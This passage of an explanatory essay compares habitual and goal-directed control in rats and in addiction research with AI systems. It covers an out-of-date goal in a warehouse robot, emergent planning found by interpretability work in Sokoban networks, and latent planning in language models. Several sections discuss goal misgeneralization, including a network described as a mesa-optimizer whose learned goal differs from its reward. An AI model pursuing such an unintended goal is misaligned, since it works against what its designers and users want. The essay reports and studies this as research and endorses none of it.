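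Byrnes proposes a more specific mechanism, in which one part of the brain learns and another is innately wired. The learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, produces thoughts, such as the idea of pressing the lever and having a drink. For each thought, it also makes a general estimate of how appealing the thought is and many narrower predictions about particular bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick. The innate part, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, combines these predictions with signals from the body to determine how motivating the thought is.

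A change in the body can then affect behaviour by two routes. Thirst can alter the general estimate, but only if the animal has learned that a particular drink is good when it is thirsty, which is called incentive learning. The other route needs no such experience. When the lever appears, a rat in need of salt still predicts that it is about to taste salt, but an innate circuit treats that prediction as good when the body is short of salt.

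The innate route doesn't help a thirsty rat at the sugar-water lever. Byrnes suggests this is because predictions of bodily events fade quickly with delay and intervening steps, while the general estimate reaches much further ahead. In the salt experiment, the lever and sound lasted eight seconds, and the squirt came the moment they ended. A rat working for sugar water had to press the lever, walk to the tray and open it before it could drink. The fading would also explain why rats adjusted at once at the flap but not at the lever. In January 2026, Byrnes added that the proposal was too simple, at least for people. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy just thinking about it, so some bodily predictions must reach further ahead.

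### How well do these accounts hold up?

In both accounts, rats store what an outcome is separately from what it is worth. The accounts differ over whether the salt result involves a world model. Dayan and Berridge call it model-based because the rat predicts a specific outcome. Byrnes objects that this lumps together a learned understanding of the world and an innate rule about salt.

Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment that gives Byrnes some support. Rats without a neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, still changed their response to signals for salt when they needed salt, so this revaluation cannot depend on a world model in the neocortex. Incentive learning, however, may depend on the cortex. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* shows incentive learning in mice and links it to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

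The salt experiment used salt and the thirst experiment used sugar water, but an experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, which Byrnes describes, makes it less likely that rats have an innate circuit for one and not the other. For one group of rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself. For the other group, this was reversed. When the experimenters later made the rats crave salt, how much the rats pressed depended on how much salt water they had drunk in training. But both groups pressed equally, even though pressing had earned salt water for only one of them. The craving seems to have made the rats more active in a place they associated with salt, without directing them to the action that had produced it.

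Earlier experience is harder to rule out. The salt rats might once have eaten something slightly salty while slightly short of salt, though Byrnes thinks this is probably not the explanation. But something similar may have happened when experimenters used weaker sugar water. Thirsty rats favoured it without having tasted it while thirsty, perhaps because it tasted enough like water, which they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

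Another possibility is that the thirsty rats were acting out of habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested in 2005 that a planner's estimate of sugar water's new value might be correct but uncertain, in which case the more certain cached value would control behavior until the rat had tasted the drink. The 1995 experiments count somewhat against this. If cached values controlled pressing, practice should have made it harder to change, but how readily it changed depended on the rats' experience of the food.

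Dayan and Berridge also describe how a goal's value can become out of date for reasons unrelated to thirst or hunger. With long experience, an animal's prediction may lose detail until the animal expects only something tasty rather than a particular food. Learning that this food now causes illness might then leave the prediction unchanged. The animal would still be acting on an expected outcome, but in a devaluation test it would look as if it had a habit.

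Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that a salty solution suppressed dopamine neuron activity in rats with enough sodium and increased it in sodium-deficient rats. The researchers knew of no other food that can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. Animals may not have an equally powerful innate circuit for everything they need.

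### A good map with the wrong destination

An AI planner can have the same problem as the thirsty rat. Suppose a warehouse robot learns over the winter that fetching heaters earns a high reward. When summer comes, it still knows where everything is and plans efficient routes to heaters that nobody wants. A better map would only help it reach them faster. Even if the robot learned to predict that customers would send the heaters back, its plans would change only if it gave some weight to what customers want.

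In this example the value was once right but is now out of date. It could also have been wrong from the start, for instance if the designers had rewarded the robot for moving boxes rather than for filling orders. In both cases the robot could know the warehouse perfectly, and predict exactly what its actions would do, but still put the wrong value on the results. Engineers who test only a system's predictions would not notice this mistake.

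How easily a planner's values go out of date depends partly on where it gets them. Byrnes discussed this in an earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), but later withdrew it because of its many mistakes and referred readers to the 2024 account. The post argued that a program that learns about reward only from rewards it has received could not behave like the salt-deprived rats. This limitation applies to model-free programs and to some planners, such as the game-playing program MuZero, which learns to predict rewards from experience. It does not apply to a planner that can check imagined situations against the true reward function, as AlphaZero can in board games.

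This distinction does not depend on the parts of Byrnes's brain theory that have since changed. AlphaZero can use the rules of chess to check whether a position is a win, but no equivalent rules define what people want from a warehouse robot, let alone from a system with broader responsibilities.

The comparison with rats also fails in an important way, because rats have innate circuits that revalue salt the first time they run short of it, and a trained network has nothing similar unless someone builds it. Researchers can build simple versions. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a learning agent with a drive function, which measures how far its simulated body is from a healthy balance. The researchers used this agent to model how the taste of salt and the need for it act together.

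A similar mechanism in a warehouse robot would have to track its customers' needs rather than a body's. Its designers would have to decide in advance which changes mattered, find a way to measure them, and make sure the measurements altered the value of the outcomes the robot was considering. Even an innate circuit that evolution took a very long time to shape doesn't always produce useful behaviour. Robinson and Berridge's rats gnawed a metal lever, although it wasn't salty and pressing it had never given them salt.

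### Is it a mistake to pursue what training rewarded?

Some people would object that an agent like this has not misgeneralized, because it is pursuing what training rewarded. One participant made this argument on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in an exchange over whether human evolution is a useful analogy for training AI. A common example of what can look like a badly generalized goal is people's desire for ice cream. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and fat because these helped their ancestors survive, and people now seek out ice cream, which does little for their survival.

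The participant disagreed, arguing that a person who eats ice cream and finds it rewarding becomes more likely to eat it again, which is what reward is expected to do. What evolution selected for is irrelevant, because the person did not learn in the ancestral environment. An AI system could acquire a bad goal in the same way only if it behaved badly during training and received a reward for it. Engineers can also choose both the training data and the rewards, whereas evolution could not choose both for a person's lifetime.

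Another participant replied that natural selection and learning within a lifetime can both count as training, but accepted that an agent doing what it was rewarded for is a different problem from one that generalizes badly. In the first case, the danger would be that designers reward the wrong thing, perhaps because it is simpler to specify than what they want.

The objection seems right about ice cream, but it doesn't apply to the thirsty rats. Training rewarded them for earning sugar water and pellets while hungry, not for treating the two as equally good when thirsty. They generalized incorrectly by applying values learned while hungry to thirst, a state in which they had experienced neither reward.

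The objection also doesn't apply to the agent that ran past the coin, because it was rewarded for reaching the coin, not for moving right. The participant who raised the objection accepted that systems can fail in this way, and gave misleading correlations in the training data as one cause.

The distinction affects how to fix such a system. If training rewarded the wrong outcome, more of the same training will reinforce the mistake, so the designers have to change the reward. If the reward was right but training left out some conditions the system now faces, the system needs to experience the outcomes under those conditions, as the rats did when they drank sugar water while thirsty.

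## What goes wrong under each kind of control?

An outdated habit can make a rat press a lever for food it has no use for, and an outdated goal can make it press just as often. Psychiatrists face a similar puzzle with people who check a lock twenty times, or who keep taking a drug even though they are losing their job and family because of it. Researchers have disagreed for about twenty years over whether such people are acting from habits they can no longer control or pursuing something they want.

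### Slips and compulsions

A slip of action is a practised response that someone makes in a familiar setting while meaning to do something else, such as driving to the old office in the first week of a new job. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, imagine a man called Tom who drinks a beer whenever he gets home from work. One day his wife buys the wrong beer, and he takes his usual large gulp before he notices. Habit can explain the gulp, but most people could control what they did next.

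People with obsessive-compulsive disorder find this much harder. They repeat actions such as washing or checking, often knowing they are overdoing it. Claire Gillan and colleagues tested whether these compulsions might be habits. Patients learned responses that earned particular outcomes. When some outcomes became worthless, the patients kept responding for them more than healthy people did.

As de Wit and colleagues suggested, the patients may instead have ordinary habits but weak goal-directed control. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, lists studies that found the same difficulty in people with schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease, autism or social anxiety, and in young children. It would be surprising if all these groups had unusually strong habits. Stress, alcohol and lack of sleep can also make people less sensitive to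 devaluation. A night of poor sleep doesn't give people extra practice at a task, so it probably has this effect by interfering with goal-directed control.

The two explanations can also both be true, if habit produces the response and weak control fails to stop it. *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (Ersche, 2024) argues that obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction both involve poor inhibition by the prefrontal cortex. Most people can break a habit that has stopped being useful, but those with poor inhibition may be unable to.

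### The habit theory of addiction

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins set out the best-known habit theory of addiction in 2005. People first take a drug because they want its effects. With repetition, places and objects linked to the drug come to trigger drug seeking, whether or not the person still wants the drug. In some people the habit then becomes a compulsion. According to Hogarth, a habit weakens once the person experiences the outcome as bad, but a compulsion does not. Everitt and Robbins link these changes to a shift of control from the ventral striatum to the dorsal striatum above it.

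Experiments with rats suggest that drugs can speed up habit formation. In *Amphetamine exposure enhances habit formation*, Killcross and Nelson (2006) gave rats amphetamine for seven days before training them to press a lever for food. After a short period of training that leaves other rats goal-directed, these rats kept pressing the lever even when the food had been devalued. In a later experiment, *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that also received a dopamine-blocking drug during training remained sensitive to devaluation. LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund (2013) found in *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* that repeated doses of cocaine also produced habits.

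Alcohol seems to produce habits sooner than sugar does. *Bad habits–good goals?* describes rats that were insensitive to devaluation after four weeks of working for alcohol, while rats working for sugar were still goal-directed after eight. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, Mangieri, Cofresí and Gonzales (2012) trained rats to press for sugar water with or without alcohol. After limited training on an interval schedule, the rats that got alcohol ignored devaluation, but those that got only sugar water did not. Rats that earned the same alcoholic drink on a ratio schedule also remained sensitive to devaluation. After longer training, all three groups ignored it, so alcohol made the habit form sooner but was not necessary for it.

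The effect is also much weaker when animals have a choice. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016), rats received cocaine and then learned two actions with different rewards. They responded normally to devaluation, and were more sensitive than other rats when the experimenters broke the link between an action and its reward. Hogarth argues that a person with an addiction is more like these rats than like a rat with a single lever, because daily life offers many actions and rewards. Hogarth also points out that rats with a drug habit cut back as soon as pressing the lever delivers the devalued drug again. People usually get the drug they seek, so an ordinary habit should not last long after the drug has lost its value.

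### Cocaine and electric shocks

The idea of compulsion is meant to answer this objection, and researchers usually test it by punishing rats for seeking a drug. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* (2014) describes an experiment in which about 20% of rats kept seeking cocaine despite mild electric shocks to their feet after 100 days of taking the drug, but not after 40. In *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* (2023), 18% of rats were highly resistant to punishment. Ersche gives a similar figure for people, saying that 15% to 20% of drug users are thought to become addicted.

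A rat that accepts a shock to get cocaine may be insensitive to punishment, or it may want cocaine enough to endure the shock. Hogarth compared 15 studies that measured both resistance to punishment and how much animals valued the drug, for example by how hard they would work for it. In 11 of them, the animals that resisted punishment also valued the drug more. In the other four, animals resisted punishment without valuing the drug more.

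*Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* (2023) supports the habit theory more directly, because the researchers devalued intravenous cocaine by satiety instead of inferring a habit from the response to shocks. The link they found between punishment resistance and habit does not show that one causes the other. *Bad habits–good goals?* also describes two alcohol studies with conflicting results. In one, rats with strong alcohol-seeking habits were more likely to become resistant to punishment. In the other, the rats with the most signs of addiction were no more habitual than the rest.

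*Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation* (2025) links cocaine-seeking habits, and their persistence under punishment, to a possible cause in the brain, the loss of the dopamine transporter in support cells called astrocytes. The transporter is a protein that removes dopamine after its release. The rats worked for 15 minutes at a time for cocaine, and every tenth press turned on a light associated with the drug. This resembles the long search that people often make for drugs, but it makes it less clear that the pressing was a habit, since the rats may have been pressing partly to see the light.

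### A new puzzle every day

Finding a drug often takes planning, because the user has to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a price. In *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment that required this kind of flexibility. Each day for 20 days, 34 rats had to solve a new puzzle to reach a lever that delivered cocaine. One puzzle required them to press a different lever exactly four times, wait for a tone and then turn a wheel twice. If they pressed five times, or poked their noses into a hole instead of turning the wheel, they had to start again.

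Solving the puzzle gave a rat five minutes with the cocaine lever, followed by a 25-minute break. The rats improved over each day, but at the end only about 45% of their responses were correct. If a rat took too long, its next response brought out the cocaine lever anyway, so that all the rats had similar access to the drug.

The rats nevertheless developed several signs of addiction. They took more cocaine as the weeks passed, worked harder for it when the dose per press fell, and returned to the lever when pressing it turned on a light that had accompanied the drug. Singer and colleagues classified five of the 15 rats that completed the tests as addiction-prone. After the puzzle training, these five accepted stronger shocks to get cocaine than before, while the other ten did not. The selection may explain part of this difference, because shock tolerance at the end was one of the criteria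 for calling a rat addiction-prone. But both groups became willing to work harder for cocaine.

Singer and colleagues then blocked dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In eight rats, blocking it in the nucleus accumbens core, part of the ventral striatum, reduced work on the puzzles. In seven others, blocking it in the dorsolateral striatum, which rats need for habits, increased puzzle-solving or had no effect, depending on the dose. The habit theory predicts the opposite after weeks of drug use.

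The experiment shows that rats can develop signs of addiction without a fixed routine for getting the drug. Habit may still have played a part, because the rats pressed the same lever for the drug every day, and the tests with shocks and falling doses used that lever rather than the puzzles. Singer and colleagues doubt that pressing it had become a habit, since the rats took most of their cocaine in the first minute and then slowed down, but they did not test this by devaluing the cocaine. They did devalue sugar for 12 other rats that solved similar puzzles to get it. Those rats tried less hard when full, which suggests that puzzle-solving was goal-directed, at least for sugar.

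### Do people take drugs out of habit?

Hogarth found 11 devaluation tests with people who used drugs. Eight did not support the habit theory, because heavier users or people with addictions adjusted as well as the others. In one of these eight, which resembled de Wit's experiment with shocks, people with cocaine addiction stopped responding for the disconnected wrist to the same extent as other people. In the other three tests, which did support the theory, the people who adjusted less also knew less about how the task worked, and Hogarth suspects they had not been paying attention.

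Results from the two-step test of planning were similarly mixed. Four of nine comparisons linked drug use or dependence to less planning or more model-free choice. In one of the four, the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how quickly people processed information.

Hogarth's own explanation is that people with addictions value the drug too highly, especially when they feel bad. In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco and food, then smoked until they had had enough. Those put in a good mood then chose tobacco less than before, as expected under goal-directed control, but those put in a bad mood chose it more. The value of tobacco seems to have risen with their distress. Many surveys also find that using drugs to cope with distress helps explain the link between psychiatric symptoms and addiction, but most of them questioned people only once, so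 they cannot establish what causes what.

The eight negative tests are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers have had trouble producing habits in healthy people in the laboratory, so a similar test may not detect a stronger tendency to form them in drug users. Most participants were also pressing keys they had only just learned to use. A smoker might choose tobacco points thoughtfully in a test but still light a cigarette after breakfast without thinking. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (van Timmeren and Clark, 2026) distinguishes tests of a general tendency to form habits from tests of habits specific to an addiction, and most human studies have used general tests.

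Ersche objects that Hogarth counts studies for and against the habit theory instead of combining their effect sizes, and cites several studies that link stronger habits to more severe addiction. Ersche also denies that the theory treats people with addictions as "autonomous robots". They may intend to stop and fully understand the harm, yet still respond to things that remind them of the drug. Ersche accepts that drug use may remain goal-directed when opportunities are unpredictable, and that poor inhibition can affect both kinds of control.

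Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, take a position between the two. They argue that drug use can become a habit in particular circumstances, such as stress, without any general loss of goal-directed control. They cite the automatic tendency of people with alcohol problems to approach alcohol, which intensive training can change. Their view would explain why people with addictions often do well on laboratory tasks unrelated to drug use, but it also makes the theory harder to test with those tasks.

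Gambling lets researchers study addiction without a drug that acts directly on the brain. Van Timmeren and Clark's review found no devaluation studies of people with gambling disorder. In three studies with the two-step task, people with gambling problems planned less than others. But when 30 regular slot-machine players did the task in a casino and in a café, they planned more in the casino. If gambling surroundings simply triggered habits, the players would more likely have planned less there.

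There is good evidence that people and rats can seek drugs in a goal-directed way, and that this is enough for some signs of addiction to develop. The evidence that habit drives addiction in people is weaker, but no test has ruled it out for routines repeated over years.

### The pull of a signal

Animals can also go wrong because a signal for reward attracts them. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola, 2015), a lever slid into the chamber for eight seconds beneath a flashing light, and sugar water then arrived in a separate receptacle. The 48 rats did not have to do anything to get it. While they waited, some went mainly to the receptacle, but others spent more of the time pressing the lever.

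Morrison and colleagues then used illness to devalue the sugar water for half the rats. In the extinction test, these rats went to the receptacle less but did not lose interest in the lever. Nearly all the change came from rats that had preferred the receptacle in training. In a later drinking test, many rats that had been made ill refused sugar water altogether.

An animal planning to get sugar water would have no reason to approach the lever, since pressing it earned nothing. Approaching it could in principle have been a habit, because sugar water always followed and might have rewarded the approach by accident. But the rats that craved salt could not have been repeating a practised response, because until then they had always avoided the lever.

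Revaluation changed how strongly the signal attracted rats in the salt experiment but not in this one. Part of the reason may be that Morrison's rats had not tasted sugar water since their illness. Like the rats that performed two actions in order, they may have adjusted only the response closer to the drink, which here was their response to the receptacle rather than the lever.

A signal can also strengthen an action that does earn a reward. Eder and Dignath describe rats that learned to associate one signal with sugar and another with food pellets. Separately, the rats learned to earn one food by pulling a chain and the other by pressing a lever. When a signal appeared, they worked harder at the action that earned the matching food. After one food had made them ill, they worked less for it overall, but its signal still made them work harder. This could not have been an ordinary habit, because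 the rats had never practised the action with the signal present.

People can sometimes resist this effect. In an experiment by Eder and Dignath, signals for a particular lemonade made people press more for it. The experimenters then made that lemonade taste unpleasant. The signals stopped working when people had to, after each block, drink the lemonade they had earned. When people could take it home in bottles instead, the effect disappeared at first but returned in the second block. A strong and immediate loss of value can therefore remove a signal's effect, while a mild one may not.

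Signals for drugs might cause relapse in the same way, and rats that are drawn to signals for reward also tend to seek drugs more. But van Timmeren and Clark cite a combined analysis of 14 studies that compared people with and without a substance addiction. It found no significant difference between the two groups in how much a signal strengthened the action that earned the matching reward.

### When plans go wrong

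Goal-directed control can fail even when habits and signals play no part. A planner with a wrong world model may choose an action that doesn't have the result it expects. This may be what happened in the three human tests that seemed to support the habit theory. Someone who has misunderstood which key earns which picture may keep pressing the key for a worthless picture while trying to earn money. Rats may make a similar mistake. *Bad habits–good goals?* describes rats that were still goal-directed after eight weeks of drinking alcohol. When the experimenters then swapped the rewards earned by two levers, these rats failed to adjust to devaluation, while rats without alcohol succeeded. The review treats this as a sign of habit, but the rats may have been planning as if each lever still earned its old reward.

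A planner with an accurate model can still stop its search too early. Suppose a student is considering another drink the night before an exam. If she thinks only about the next hour, the drink looks good, and she sees the mistake only if she thinks as far as the morning. According to Hogarth, people plan less in the two-step task when they must remember something else at the same time, and more when they can earn extra points for accuracy. This suggests that planning takes effort, although the task doesn't measure how far ahead people look.

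Some theories explain addiction as a failure to consider distant consequences, but the evidence is mixed. Hogarth describes an experiment in which 127 student drinkers chose between points for alcohol and points for food. Those with more symptoms of alcohol problems chose alcohol more often, but they were as likely as the others to switch to food when the alcohol points were delayed or the food reward was larger. In another study, students said they would buy less alcohol if they had responsibilities the next day, but the reduction was smaller among those with a family history of alcoholism.

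A planner that has a good model and searches far enough ahead can also do harm if it pursues a harmful outcome. The value it places on that outcome may be out of date, as it was for the thirsty rats, or may be high at the moment of choice but conflict with what the person wants at other times. In Hogarth's account of addiction, for example, distress briefly makes the drug more important than work, health or family. Being good at planning then makes the harm worse. Singer's rats faced a new puzzle every day, and worked at the puzzles faster as they became harder. People with gambling problems may find new sources of money when the old ones run out.

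Blocking one route may therefore do little to stop a capable planner, but changing how much it values the outcome can work immediately. Smokers chose tobacco less often after they had smoked as much as they wanted, used a nicotine spray or read health warnings, even before they had experienced tobacco as less rewarding. The effect lasts only as long as the new value does, as the smokers in a bad mood showed.

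The table compares these failures. The entries for a search cut short, and some of those for a wrong world model, are inferred mainly from how planning works, because few experiments have isolated either mistake.

| Failure | Does it persist when circumstances change? | Does it get round obstacles? | Does revaluing the outcome stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Yes, in a familiar setting | No, the same response recurs | Not at once, but experience of the worse outcome often does |
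| Compulsion, if it is a habit that resists experience | Yes, even under punishment | No, for the same reason | No, by definition |
| Reaction to a reward signal | Yes, while the signal still appears | Not by itself, though it can strengthen an action that does | Sometimes: a strong loss of value or a new bodily need can change it |
| Wrong world model | Yes, until the agent corrects the model | Only if the model represents them correctly | Not reliably: the agent may give up the wrong action |
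| Search cut short | Often, if the harm lies beyond the point where the search stops | Only those within reach of the search | Only if the search reaches the revalued outcome |
| Out-of-date goal value | Yes, until the agent learns the new value | Yes, if the agent plans well | Yes, once the new value reaches the planner |
| Skilled pursuit of a harmful outcome | Yes, and the agent adapts its methods | Yes | Yes, for as long as the new value lasts |

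## Which kind of control do trained AI systems have?

Habits and plans fail in different ways, so it would help to know which of them controls a given AI system. The training method may not settle this. A system trained without a model should act from habit and one with a world model should plan, but a commenter on Shimi's post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* objected that powerful model-free systems also seem goal-directed. The commenter was almost certainly Rohin Shah, since Shimi's answer attributes the tic-tac-toe example to the commenter.

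Shah's examples were OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex video games, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search switched off. AlphaZero is the weakest example because its network learned from the results of search.

Shah treats the difference as one of degree. A program that gets through a maze by always following the right-hand wall has no map, yet it seems somewhat goal-directed. A program that has a map but never corrects it when the maze changes seems less goal-directed than one that updates its map. Shah's sense of the term is looser than the psychologists', because the wall-follower would keep going even if the exit became worthless. Researchers have had to look inside a network to find out whether it predicts the consequences of its actions.

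### Planning that nobody built in

The first hints came from behaviour. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on the two-step task. Activity in such a network carries over from one step to the next. After they froze the network's connections, its choices still followed the pattern expected of a planner. But a model-free learner with a good memory can look like a planner, so the result did not show how the network made its choices.

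A year later, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The network had no built-in world model, but it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This suggests that it wasn't only looking up responses.

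Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for direct evidence of planning in a network of the same kind, which they trained on 250 million moves. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

At each square of the board, each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers might record which way the agent would next push a box off that square, with five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. They tested the guess with a linear probe, a very simple program that gives each answer k a score

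score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers and w(k) is a list of weights that the probe learns from recorded games. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. A second set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Both sets did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had already worked out much of what the agent was going to do.

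The probes' outputs, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first formed a short route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later behavior more accurately.

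A network can contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows mattered by changing them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short path. They also added the weights for the direction leading onto the long path to the numbers where that path began. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they had altered. Similar changes with random weights had this result only about 30% of the time.

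In another 200 levels, the experimenters tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route. They succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random weights. After such changes, the probes often showed a new route on the board, which suggests that the experimenters had changed a plan rather than just the next move.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from individual examples. But the plans appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra time, as one would expect if the network was using that time to plan.

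### How the Sokoban network searches

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied similar networks in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They could predict the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Training had encouraged this circling, which gave the network more time to compute.

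A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced how the network builds a plan. The network has separate grids of numbers, called path channels, for movement in each direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Small patterns of connections then extend the route, so that a high number on one square raises the number on the next square along. These connections encode where each push leads, which is part of a world model.

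The same connections also remove bad routes. A wall produces a negative number, which spreads back along the route and erases it. If two routes for the same box are open, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from what training rewarded. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the path channels don't depend on a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect box and target first. The researchers were able to use this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a network trained without a model can learn both to plan and to pursue a goal slightly different from its reward.

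Sokoban may make learning to plan unusually easy, because the network has a place for each square of the board and a plan can spread from one square to the next. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network with a different design. Their work left open whether general-purpose networks learn to plan in less orderly settings.

### Do language models plan?

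A language model writes one token, roughly a word, at a time, and nothing in its basic training requires it to think ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning that does not appear in the text. They counted a model as planning only if it contains a representation of a later word that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

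In one test, models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only if the word after it will be "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family of open models, the version with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented the coming word. The models got "an" wrong more often when the researchers switched these features off, and models that had failed before often got it right when the features were made five times stronger. Neither change made much difference when the right answer was "a", which is much more common in English. The models seem to write "a" by default and to use a plan only when the right word is "an".

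The same models planned less well in verse. Given the first line of a couplet, the larger ones settled on a rhyming sound before they reached the end of the second line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the models' internal representation of that sound, the line ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so the models had apparently chosen a rhyme without planning the words that would lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found both steps in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which settled on "rabbit" and wrote a line that led up to it.

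Other studies find planning more widely. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. When several routes were correct, the models also held more information about a correct route they did not take than about an unrelated route.

A model can contain information about its future output without planning it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a program that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output but no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that affects what the model writes. By the stricter standard, that the information must affect the output, the open models that Hanna and Ameisen studied plan only over short distances. Planning increased with model size,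 and these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may understate how much the leading models plan.

The kind of training may matter as well as the model's size. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

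### Turning search into a quick response

Engineers also work in the opposite direction, training a fast network to reproduce what a slow search found. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of a game, then adjusts its network to favour the moves that ranked highest in the search. Developers can similarly train a language model to immediately give an answer that it first reached through long reasoning.

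Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built a system in which this change resembles the formation of a habit. It has a planner with an accurate world model, four quick "reactive" networks, and a selector that chooses which to use. Each move takes one unit of time, and each step of planning takes another half unit. The selector bases its choice on how much the four networks differ on the next move, how far away the goal is, and what happened over the last few choices, without observing the task directly. In a box-pushing task, the system needed about 24 units of time on average, compared with 45 for the best strategy that always planned or always reacted.

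In a further experiment, the reactive networks kept learning by copying the planner's moves. At first the selector often used the planner, particularly in unfamiliar situations. As the networks copied more plans, their disagreements shrank and the selector used the planner less. By the end of training, the system had stopped planning in all three tasks that Labiosa and Hanna tried.

This combines several theories of habit. The quick response replaces planning because planning takes time, as Keramati and colleagues proposed, and because the quick response has become reliable, as in the 2005 model by Daw, Niv and Dayan. The reactive networks copy actions without learning from reward, much like the habit controller in the model by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig. When Labiosa and Hanna made the effects of actions slightly random, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly because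 long plans became less useful. This resembles people's behaviour in a more complex version of the two-step task.

The system would probably share a habit's main weakness. Disagreement between the networks measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not whether the goal is still worth reaching. If the goal lost its value but everything looked the same, the networks would still agree, so the selector would be unlikely to call the planner.

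An agent can also learn to stop deliberating when it has no separate planner to imitate. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) treats thinking as an action that changes the agent's internal state but earns no reward and does not change the world. In its example, an agent is in a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end. Before learning, the agent always walks left in one internal state and right in the other. After one round of learning, an agent that starts in the state where it walked left switches to the other state and then walks right. After four rounds it walks right without switching when the reward is near, and after ten it never switches.

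Thinking disappears because it delays the reward. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives on the agent's fifth move, and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth. The reward is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if the agent sets off at once, and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if it spends a step thinking first. Thinking first is better only when the agent's immediate response is bad enough to justify the delay. Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible policy in their model never thinks. But that policy has the right response ready for every situation, and a real network may lack the capacity to store that many responses.

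The comparison with habits fails in two cases. First, a network trained on the results of search may itself search. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network trained this way, as AlphaZero's is, looked ahead internally. Second, engineers can train a network to carry out a search. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Searchformer, which Lehnert and colleagues trained to imitate the steps of a search algorithm on Sokoban. It later solved puzzles in fewer steps than the algorithm. A fast response may therefore contain a prediction, whereas a habit by definition does not depend on one.

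Second, a rat with a habit still has its goal-directed system, which can take over again when the surroundings change. If engineers release only the fast network, and that network has not learned to plan internally, the AI has no goal-directed system to take over.

### Systems designed with both

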